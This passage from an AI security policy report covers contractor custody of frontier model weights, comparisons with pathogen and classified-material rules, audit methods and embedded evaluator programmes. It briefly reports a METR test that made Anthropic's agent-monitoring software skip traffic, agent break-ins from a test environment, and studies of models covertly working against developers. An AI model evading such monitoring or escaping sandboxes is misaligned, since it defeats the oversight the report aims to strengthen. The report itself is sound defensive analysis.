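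There is a strong argument for holding contractors to the same security level as the developer. If a developer protects its weights at SL3 and gives a copy to a firm at SL2, a thief will attack the firm, and the developer's own spending on security does little to protect that copy.

The objection to requiring SL3 or SL4 from every firm is the cost. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. That is more than a third of the fictional firm's staff, and none of them would be testing models. Security firms can provide shared monitoring for less, but they would be another contractor with access to the firm's systems. If developers required SL3 or SL4 from everyone, small evaluators might disappear and leave the work to a few large ones.

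The usual proposal is for the firm to work on the AI developer's systems. The developer then protects the weights at its own level of security, and the firm doesn't have to secure a copy. The firm still has to protect its logins, laptops, transcripts and findings. Insiders also remain a serious risk, because an engineer authorized to use the reduced-safeguard model can misuse it without stealing it. But a firm with 12 employees can provide these protections.

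Working on A's systems causes a different problem for M, because A can see the prompts, which reveal M's concerns about the product it may buy. Anthropic began rolling out a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in autumn 2026. It runs automated monitoring but lets the customer keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. That could help M, though the system is still new and Anthropic would still run the model. M could also ask A to install the model in M's own secure facility and have the firm's engineers work there. M would then have to protect the weights to the same standard as A, which a defence ministry can afford much more easily than the firm can.

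Requiring the same security level of every contractor would be a mistake. Even a small firm that holds a copy of the weights should match the developer's security level or give up the copy. If a firm only logs in to the developer's servers, it can spend its money on preventing misuse by its staff and protecting its records of model flaws and test results.

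## Custody rules for pathogens, classified work and software exploits

Developers have mostly written their own custody rules for dangerous models, and those rules are only a few months old. Laboratories that keep deadly germs and companies that hold military secrets have worked under government rules for much longer. Firms that write hacking tools have fewer rules, but their product is more like an AI model because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

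### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

A US laboratory needs federal permission to keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or more than a small amount of ricin. The Select Agent Program grants this permission under a 2002 law against bioterrorism. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates agents that threaten people, APHIS, an Agriculture Department service, regulates those that threaten animals and plants, and some agents fall under both. The CDC's rules, published in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, list 44 agents and toxins.

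Each registration covers one physical location and specific agents and activities, and lasts at most three years. A laboratory registered to study plague in one building can't move the work across town or start studying another listed bacterium without approval.

The laboratory must also appoint a Responsible Official with the authority to enforce the rules. This person must be physically present at the site and make sure someone inspects every registered room each year. If the official leaves, the laboratory must tell the government immediately, and it may keep using the agents only if it appoints an approved replacement.

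The US Attorney General runs a security check on the official, on anyone who owns at least half of a private laboratory or manages its work with the agents, and on everyone with access. Anyone who can get hold of an agent counts as having access, so a person with a freezer key needs approval even if they never open the freezer. The government can refuse anyone a police or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approved staff may not share keycards or passwords, and a cleaner without approval needs a continuous escort wherever they might reach an agent.

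When one laboratory sends an agent to another, both normally need to be registered for that agent, and the CDC or APHIS must authorise the shipment beforehand. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and report the package if it is 48 hours late.

The rules on stock differ for toxins and living agents. A laboratory has to record how much of each toxin it currently has and who used the rest. For a bacterium or virus in long-term storage, it has to record how many containers it acquired, where it keeps them and who takes them out, but not a running quantity. The difference makes sense because living agents, unlike toxins, can reproduce. A scientist could take a trace of a bacterial culture and grow more elsewhere, leaving the original tube in the freezer.

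Government inspectors can arrive without warning and copy any record. The laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately, even if it has already recovered the missing item.

The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added stricter security for the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1. Thirteen of the 44 entries on the select agent list are now in this tier. A laboratory that holds Tier 1 agents must judge for itself whether each person is suitable before granting access, and must keep reassessing them afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues. It also needs three physical barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must be able to hold an intruder until they arrive. Anyone who works with smallpox without an escort also needs a Top Secret clearance.

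A weakened strain can be exempt from these rules, but under the eCFR text they apply again if anyone restores its ability to cause disease. Laboratories also need approval before doing certain experiments that could make an agent more dangerous, such as by making it resistant to drugs.

### Companies that hold classified information

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets out how contractors must protect classified information they receive from the government or produce for it. According to *NISPOM in 2026* (Jones, 2026), a post on a job board for people with security clearances, the manual became a federal regulation on February 24, 2021. Assessors from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency check that companies follow it.

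A company can get a facility clearance only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it for work that requires access to classified information. Before granting the clearance, the government examines the company's ownership and clears its senior managers.

Employees need personal clearances, which require a government background investigation. They also need a reason to see each secret, called need-to-know. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on radar has no right to read Top Secret files about submarines, and whoever holds those files is supposed to refuse access.

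The company appoints a security officer and a senior official responsible for insider threats, and reports worrying information about its cleared staff. It counts its Top Secret items every year and keeps a system for tracking less sensitive ones. Before giving a subcontractor anything classified, it must confirm that the subcontractor has the right clearance and pass on the contract's security instructions. An AI evaluator could similarly get the developer's approval for each freelancer before sharing a login or a test result with them.

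The ownership rules are especially relevant to contractors whose clients compete. The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines a US company as under foreign control or influence when a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it is used, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work.

The remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has. If a foreign investor has a minority stake and no right to a seat on the board, the company's directors can pass a resolution that excludes the investor from classified information. If the investor has a board seat, the company needs a formal security agreement and independent directors with clearances. If a foreign parent controls the company, the government may insist on a proxy agreement, under which cleared US citizens vote the parent's shares and run the business. The parent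 keeps the profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the company.

A developer could ask for similar protection when a rival buys into one of its contractors. Meta's 49 per cent stake in Scale AI would have fallen just short of the 50 per cent ownership test in the pathogen rules. A test based on power over the company would have drawn attention to Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta and stayed on Scale's board. Under a proxy arrangement, Meta could have kept its share of Scale's profits without having an employee on the board, though it might have paid less for the stake. A developer could enforce such terms only if it had negotiated the right to do so in its contract, whereas the government can suspend a company's clearance.

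### The exploits that Peter Williams sold

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to break into a device. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence company L3Harris, develops these tools for the US government and its allies.

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's electronic intelligence agency, became Trenchant's general manager. In February 2026 a US judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison for selling the company's tools to a Russian broker. He had pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, and admitted taking eight exploit components over three years.

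Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. This protected it from outside hackers but didn't stop Williams, an executive, from taking it. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes how he copied the code to a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved it to his own computer, removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant, and sent it to the broker, Operation Zero, over an encrypted connection. He used the name John Taylor. His first contract, in 2022, was worth about $240,000, and a later one promised $2 million for a single tool. Altogether the contracts promised more than $4 million, of which he received at least $1.3 million.

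Williams first approached the broker about 30 months before Trenchant learned, in October 2024, that some of its code had reached a foreign seller. The FBI told the company, according to the Zero Day report on his restitution. Trenchant opened an internal inquiry and assigned Williams to oversee it. The inquiry found no break-in, only that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet.

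Trenchant later suspended and fired another employee, who told TechCrunch that he was a scapegoat. According to Lawfare, he said he worked on Apple's iOS and had no access to the Chrome exploits the company suspected him of leaking. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's actions.

The FBI meanwhile interviewed Trenchant's staff. In June 2025 Williams sold another tool for a promised $500,000, although he knew about the investigation. In an interview that July he told agents the thief had probably copied the code to a portable device. When they confronted him with evidence at a later meeting, he admitted that he had copied it that way himself.

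In May 2026 the court ordered Williams to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of $1.3 million under his plea agreement. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on Williams's estimate of what two of the tools were worth to the company. The payments do not recover the code, and Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026) reported that, according to the US Treasury, Operation Zero had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

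Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products and not classified. An FBI official quoted by SecurityWeek called the victim a "cleared defense contractor", so the company had a clearance. But if the lawyer was right, the rules for handling classified material may not have covered the tools. Frontier models are usually unclassified too, so a firm with cleared staff and a secure building can still decide for itself how carefully to handle them.

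Trenchant could have disabled portable drives on its secure network or required a second employee to unlock each transfer. Either might have stopped the thefts, unless Williams had the authority to override it. The company's worst mistake was putting a man with access to the missing code in charge of the search for the thief, which was a conflict of interest even if nobody suspected him.

### When vetted people leak

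The 2001 anthrax letters are the best-known case involving a pathogen. The letters, sent to news organisations and two US senators, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

The FBI's evidence included genetic markers linking the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Other people also had access to material from the flask.

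The letters are weak evidence about today's pathogen rules because they were sent before Congress passed the 2002 law, when federal rules dealt mainly with shipments between laboratories. But if the FBI was right about Ivins, counting flasks would not have helped, since he could have grown spores from a small sample. He also helped investigators examine powder from one of the letters, much as Williams later oversaw the investigation into his own thefts. Investigators were suspicious of the long evenings Ivins had spent alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings. Tier 1 laboratories must now limit after-hours access to people whom the Responsible Official or a deputy has specifically approved.

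Edward Snowden took a large collection of files from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, and the agency's controls failed to stop him. He had a Top Secret clearance and worked there for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. He had also been a systems administrator, which gave him much wider access than most employees had. He gave the files to journalists because, he said, the public ought to know about mass surveillance. A US appeals court later found that one of the programmes he exposed had been illegal.

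The NSA responded with a two-person rule that stopped administrators from accessing sensitive data alone. Its director also planned to cut the number of administrators by about 90 per cent. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had only partly implemented its new security measures.

Two-person control of administrators doesn't cover ordinary readers. Reality Winner joined an NSA contractor in February 2017 with a Top Secret clearance from her time in the Air Force, according to the *Government's Sentencing Memorandum*. That spring she printed a secret report and mailed it to a news site. The NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report and that only Winner had emailed the site from a work computer. The records identified her quickly, but only after she had leaked the report.

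Vetting failures are much easier to see than successes, because nobody publishes a list of the spies whom background checks kept out. These cases therefore do not show that vetting is useless. A check can find a criminal record or an undisclosed foreign employer, but it is less likely to predict that someone will run short of money, become angry or become convinced that the public needs to know something.

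### The three systems compared

The exploit column describes tools that are not classified. The United States has no equivalent of the select agent list for them.

| | Dangerous pathogens | Classified contracts | Unclassified exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may hold the item | Laboratories registered for that agent, place and activity | Companies with a facility clearance and a contract that requires access | Any company, within general laws on hacking and exports |
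| Who vets people | The Attorney General, and for Tier 1 the laboratory too | The government, with later reports from the employer | The employer |
| How the holder counts stock | Current amounts for toxins; containers and movements for stored living agents | Yearly count of Top Secret items; tracking for the rest | However the employer chooses |
| Who inspects | The CDC or APHIS, without notice; the laboratory every year | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency; the company every year | The employer, and any customer whose contract allows it |
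| What penalty can follow | Loss of registration, civil fines, or prison for holding an agent illegally | Loss of clearance, or prison for leaking secrets | Prison, forfeiture and repayment for theft |

An evaluator with a developer's unreleased model fits mostly in the last column. The developer takes the government's role in choosing the firm and setting conditions, but it can't search a criminal database or look up whether an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service.

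### What carries over to AI models

Counting copies of a model reveals very little about whether it has been stolen. If a thief copies weights from the fictional 12-person firm's server, the firm still has one copy, and its digital fingerprint still matches. Counting bacteria presents much the same problem, and the record of movements in the pathogen rules is more useful than a count. The firm can record the authorised copies of a model, the people who can open each one, and every large transfer out of the server. Software can collect most of this cheaply, but someone other than the person who makes the transfers has to read it.

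The main security advantage of models over pathogens is that contractors can use them remotely. If the government suspends a laboratory's registration, the laboratory must stop work, secure its pathogens and follow instructions for disposing of them, and the government depends on it to do so until an official arrives. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can close a contractor's account within seconds. It should practise doing so, just as pathogen laboratories must hold a security drill at least once a year.

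Closing the account doesn't recover attack code or answers that someone has already saved. If the contractor has the weights, the developer can't cut off access at all. A stolen model is worse than a stolen vial in one respect, because the thief can copy it perfectly without a laboratory. It also keeps working without further help from the person who stole it, whereas a stolen exploit can stop working when the software's maker fixes the flaw, which is why Williams's buyer paid him for updates.

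When a model stays on the developer's servers, most of the rules about buildings would waste the contractor's money, because three barriers around its office would not stop an engineer from logging in at home. The firm does need a secure room if it stores weights, and it may need one for a list of unfixed software flaws. A laboratory's registration also limits it to named agents and activities, and this is worth copying for all contractors as a limit to named models and tasks. It requires a new request whenever the work changes, which is annoying in a test that lasts a week.

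The rule about weakened strains also suits fine-tuning. A model with working safeguards is a little like a weakened strain, and further training can accidentally undo those safeguards. If the firm tunes a model for bank P and a routine retest shows that it now answers dangerous requests, the model should immediately come under the stricter custody rules, whatever the bank's intended use. Similarly, an evaluator should need the developer's approval before training a model to be better at something dangerous, because the result may be more dangerous than the model the evaluator received. Both rules add little burden if the firm already retests its models.

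A two-person rule could take a lot of staff time. Suppose defence ministry M's test involves 80 hours of work with a reduced-safeguard model. Having a second person watch all of it would take another 80 hours. If the rule covered only downloading files, adding users and changing safeguards, it might apply to six actions of 20 minutes each, adding two hours. This narrower rule would still block the route Williams used. It would not stop someone from copying a dangerous answer by hand, so it works best for large files such as weights.

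A small firm can also appoint its own responsible official. The authority to stop a project, including one the director wants to finish, matters more than being on site. The office manager could do the job part-time, with a deputy to cover holidays. Neither should investigate a leak of anything they could have taken. In a firm of 12 people, this rule may exclude almost everyone, so the developer or an outside investigator should run the inquiry, and the firm should agree to this before any leak occurs.

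Government vetting is the hardest feature to copy. A private firm can check references and criminal records where the law allows, but it generally can't order the kind of investigation behind a security clearance. Clearances can also take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. It would make more sense to keep a person's vetting valid for several years, as the pathogen rules do, and approve each model and task separately for a few days or weeks. Even then, a strict nationality or clearance requirement would shrink an already small pool of skilled testers. Such a requirement is easier to justify for the few people who handle weights or the most dangerous versions of a model than for everyone with a login.

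Need-to-know limits take few resources by comparison, because the locks that separate client teams can also restrict what each person on a team may open. But testers learn by comparing their findings, and if each sees only part of the results, they may miss a pattern that any of them would have noticed in the full set.

The duty to report a loss even after recovering the item matters more for models than for pathogens, because someone may have copied a lost laptop's disk before it was returned. The firm should therefore tell the developer as soon as it suspects a copy, without waiting for proof. Some reports will be false alarms, and each may halt the work for a day or two.

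Heavy penalties may discourage firms from reporting losses. If losing one developer's trust would cost the fictional firm 60 per cent of its revenue, its director has a strong reason to assume that the missing laptop is safe and not report it. Developers can reduce this temptation by promising not to end a contract over a loss that the firm reports promptly. Pathogen laboratories must also give staff the number of a government hotline that takes anonymous reports. At a firm of 12 people, the director would soon work out who wrote an anonymous note, so the hotline should reach someone outside the firm.

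## Auditing the contractor

A contractor can promise separate teams and a sealed test network, but its clients normally see only the contract and the finished work. In an audit, someone outside the responsible team examines the records and machines rather than relying on the firm's description of them.

### What each kind of evidence proves

At the fictional 12-person firm, an auditor might start by counting the accounts on the server, which lists 19. Twelve belong to employees, four to programs, two to approved freelancers and one to an engineer who resigned in June. The auditor should take the list from the server because a spreadsheet kept by the firm would omit any account the firm had forgotten.

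| Evidence | What the auditor does | What a good result proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access list | Compares accounts with current staff and approved projects | Every account has a known, current owner | Two people may share one login |
| Logs | Checks which accounts opened which files | What each account did | An administrator may have edited the log, or it may have gaps |
| Revocation | Tries old logins and keys | They no longer work | The firm may have closed them the day before the visit |
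| Network settings | Tries to reach an outside address from a test machine | That machine was sealed at that moment | Another machine may differ, or somebody may change the setting tomorrow |
| Conflicts register | Compares it with logs, timesheets and calendars | The records agree | No record shows what people said over lunch |
| Deletion | Searches disks and backups for the deleted files' digital fingerprints | No exact copy remains where the auditor looked | An edited copy has a different fingerprint, and a trained adapter may retain what was in the file |

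An auditor can often catch a misleading result by checking a second source. Suppose ten projects ended at different times during the year, but the firm closed all ten accounts on the Tuesday before the audit. The old logins will fail as they should, but the closing dates will show that the firm left accounts open for months. Similarly, the auditor can ask developer A how many requests its server received from the firm. If A counted 6,000 and the firm's log has 5,200, the difference needs an explanation.

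The firm may refuse to show auditors some records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. At the least, auditors should mark whatever they could not check as "not tested" in the report, because readers will assume that anything left out passed.

### Certificates and tests of the live system

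Many contractors answer questions about security with an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security that requires an organisation to identify its risks, choose controls and keep reviewing them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months.

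A SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate helps a client weed out careless contractors, because a firm that has never listed its user accounts would struggle to get either. But the contractor chooses which systems to include, and could include its office network while leaving out its test machines. A SOC 2 Type 2 report for January to June does not cover a setting changed in July. Neither standard deals specifically with staff who serve rival clients.

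Brundage and colleagues call the general problem an "abstraction error", in which auditors correctly assess the part they examined but draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. An auditor may look at the best-behaved system and miss a riskier one, or check a configuration that the company then changes. A company can also protect its public product well while leaving its internal files exposed. They wrote about developers, but the same error could occur in an audit of a contractor that has a certified office and an unchecked test network.

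Testing the live system can reveal faults that no policy document mentions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks in March attacking the software that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's traffic and become much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, and a checklist audit that only confirmed that monitoring existed would have missed it.

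The results of a live test soon go out of date, though. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each thing about as often as it changes. For the fictional firm, that could mean reviewing its conflict rules once a year and its staffing whenever it takes on a client, and using software to check its network continuously.

### Why a random sample misses rare faults

Auditors often check a sample of records because reading them all takes too long. Sampling works well for common faults. If 5 per cent of a large contractor's accounts have stayed open too long, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

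Checking a random sample of runs is a poor way to find events as rare as the break-ins from Irregular's test environment, which Anthropic initially found in six of 141,006 runs. The chance that a random sample of n runs includes at least one of those six is about 1 − (1 − n/141,006)⁶.

| Runs in the sample | Chance of including at least one of the six |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
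| 55,400 | 95% |

Reading 55,400 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person more than 9,200 hours, or over four years of work. Finding no affected runs in a sample of 1,000 wouldn't be very reassuring either, because at 95 per cent confidence the full set could still contain about 420.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every break-in they see, which is optimistic when the log is full of authorised attacks. If they recognise only half of the bad runs, the chance of catching one with a sample of 1,000 drops to 2.1 per cent.

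Trying to load an outside web page would have revealed the open connection behind those runs in a minute. Checking a contractor with 40 test environments takes 40 such attempts, one from each.

The auditor can also have software search the logs for connections to outside addresses. This finds past faults that a test of current settings would miss because they have since been repaired. The search has to cover every log, which Anthropic's first search did not, so the auditor should first compare the number of runs in the logs with an independent count, such as the bill for computing time.

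### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. (They are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3.)

| Level | Typical length | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
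| AAL-2 | Months | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, basic security failures | Faults in whatever the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new ways of evading checks | Several million a year |

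They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. Writing in January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and called the cost estimates highly uncertain.

The levels cover developers, and an audit of a contractor would differ in content and price. Checking the fictional firm's accounts and network doesn't require measuring what a frontier model can do, so it should cost much less than an AAL-1 audit. The useful part of the levels for a client is the list of what each one can miss. A two-week review that relies on the contractor's own documents supports AAL-1 confidence at best, regardless of the report's length or the auditor's reputation.

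Deeper access to a model doesn't always make an audit better. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how far it could see into the model. In the first task, the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access did.

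Access was decisive in the second task, telling whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or its answer to a different question. In the third task, detecting lies by four large language models, most of the benefit of access came from one internal layer. On kinds of lie the auditor had not trained on, more access sometimes did not improve detection, but using a larger auditor still did. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can't get one resource can sometimes make up for it with another.

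None of this work tested audits of companies, and the first two tasks used small models that the researchers had built for the purpose. Still, the second task resembles a real difficulty in auditing contractors, which can hand over doctored or carefully chosen records. Direct access to the server would probably help with that, while more records from the same source may not.

### Who should audit a contractor with rival clients

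Without entering the firm, developer A can check its own server records to see which of the firm's accounts still work and how they have been used. Those records contain nothing about developer B. But A can't use them to inspect the laptops where the firm keeps its findings, or to find out whether the firm's testers who work for A also work for B.

A developer that sends its own inspector to check how a contractor protects its secrets may learn another client's secrets. If the contractor works for developers A and B, A's inspector will want to see the conflicts register, which also covers the work for B. An inspector who notices that three more engineers joined B's project in October, and that all of them finish on December 20, may conclude that B plans a release in January.

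A shared auditor avoids this by examining everything but giving clients only a short report. Every client gets the same page, which lists a pass or fail for each control and describes any fault in the firm's own systems. For example, the auditor might report that different clients' files were properly separated but that two accounts stayed open for 11 and 40 days after the work had ended, without saying whose projects those were. The affected clients would get the details privately, because they need to check what happened on those accounts.

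An auditor shared by several AI companies learns something about each of them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this information could leak between them. They point to the "clean teams" used in mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. The auditor can also do much of its work without learning any secrets. For example, to check whether the same person opened two rivals' files, it needs staff names and access times, but the clients can be identified by number.

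Leaving clients' names out of the report helps if outsiders later obtain it. Charnock and colleagues mention that a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A client could not rely on a confidentiality promise to keep such a report out of a lawsuit.

Sharing an audit is also cheaper. If the fictional firm earns $4 million a year and a thorough audit costs $100,000, five separate audits would cost an eighth of its earnings, and its staff would spend days answering the same questions five times. One shared audit would cost each client $20,000. But all five clients would depend on one auditor's judgement, so a fault the auditor missed would affect them all. Replacing the auditor every few years would limit that risk.

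A government inspector could demand records that a private auditor can only request, and would be hard for the firm to dismiss. Government inspection makes sense for the few contractors that hold weights or reduced-safeguard models, but it would be slow and excessive for a firm that labels data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that private auditors conduct the audits, while a public-interest body sets standards and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

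Auditors should be easier to find for contractors than for models, because an ordinary security firm can compare accounts with staff lists and test a network connection. But it takes rarer skills to judge whether an evaluator's test environment is safe for running a model that attacks everything it can reach, and the people who have those skills often work for the evaluator's competitors.

### What came of the September pledges

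Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside developers' offices, with about the same access as employees who do similar work. These "embedded" evaluators would examine how a developer monitors its AI agents, what it permits the agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. The work would be year-round, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board.

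The only outside investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was far more limited. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI on seven questions agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment by giving evaluators "employee-like access".

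Anthropic has come closer to keeping its word. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

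Anthropic gives its other evaluators fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, is at an early stage and has similarly limited rights.

OpenAI named four assessors on November 16:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
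| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts and publishing results. Critics said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied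 that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because assessors who need permission to discuss work with most employees don't have the same access as an employee. But they may explain publicly what they couldn't check, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential, so readers can discount the findings accordingly.

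These programmes examine developers and reach contractors only indirectly. METR is investigating the Anthropic incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Three of those incidents began in Irregular's environment. An embedded evaluator could also ask Anthropic to list every outside firm with a working account, but could not inspect such a firm's laptops or its work for OpenAI without the firm's consent.

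Embedding a developer's own staff at a contractor would be a poor solution because they would sit among people working for a rival. A shared auditor could take their place, but keeping one there all year would be excessive for a firm with 12 employees.

Embedded evaluators are contractors themselves, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed devices, activity logs, checks on notes that leave the building and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They suggest that evaluators under strong restrictions could pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. But a waiting period for individuals doesn't help when one organisation works inside both companies at once. That organisation needs a separate team for each company, and an auditor to confirm that the teams stay separate.

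### Keeping the auditor independent

Auditors can have a stake in the result. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies also run a joint business group, Tom's Guide reports. Accenture is large enough to survive without the fee, but a harsh report could endanger the wider partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

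US accounting law has had a similar rule since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The act bars a public company's auditor from selling it certain other services, including bookkeeping, designing its financial computer systems and running its internal audit. Accounting firms can still sell these services to companies they don't audit. Auditors can sell a client tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it beforehand. An accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit within the previous year.

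The ban's effect is hard to isolate because the same act also created a body to inspect audit firms and made executives certify their companies' accounts. Evidence on the reasoning behind the ban is mixed. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that had to correct their accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that did not. They found no significant link between corrections and what a company paid its auditor for financial computer systems or internal audit work, two of the services the act banned. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor knew them better.

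That supports evaluators who say that close involvement makes them better at testing. But corrections reveal only the errors that somebody found and admitted, and an auditor with too much at stake may help hide errors. The study therefore can't rule out the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

Contractors could adopt the same ban with little difficulty. The fictional firm's auditor should not have installed the access system it audits, and should not sell the firm monitoring software that the next audit will cover. Many security firms could do one job or the other, so the firm could still find an auditor. The rule might make that impossible in model evaluation, which is a much smaller field.

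The act still lets companies pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to draw their income from several sources at AAL-2, and would bar them from taking payment from the audited company at AAL-3 and above. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work.

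An auditor's independence is easier to protect when the contractor has several clients. The clients can choose the auditor together, appoint it for three years and pay it themselves, so that the contractor can't dismiss it for an unwelcome report. No single client should be able to dismiss it either, since a client might prefer an auditor who overlooks faults in its own part of the work.

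## Contract terms and the law that binds contractors

Hardly any AI law applies to contractors directly, so most of their duties come from contracts. The contract determines whether the fictional 12-person firm may reuse developer A's data, how soon it has to report a break-in, and who pays for the damage.

### Sharing out the controls

Hurel and colleagues match their risks with technical controls, which are features of the computer systems, procedural controls, which are things people do, and contract terms. They also mark each set as the developer's job or a joint one. These are some of their examples:

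| Risk | Technical control (developer) | Procedural control (joint, with one exception) | Contract term (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An environment that blocks exports | Rules for storing transcripts | Destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | Access limited to the task | Review of query patterns (developer alone) | No logging of answers for distillation |
| Safety bypass | Sandboxed fine-tuning | Time-limited testing | Responsible disclosure |
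| Weaponisation | Access tiers | Vetting | Reports of dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | Secure handling environments | Security training | Notice of incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Hardware security keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | A security assessment before access starts |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry | Termination checklists | An end date |

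The paper's summary mentions controls that fall to evaluators, but the table assigns them none. That is odd, because only the fictional firm can stop its engineers from leaving transcripts on a laptop. The table also has no row for model manipulation, which Hurel and colleagues rate as a high risk for anyone with write access. A fine-tuning firm would have to add one, with retesting every tuned model as the procedural control.

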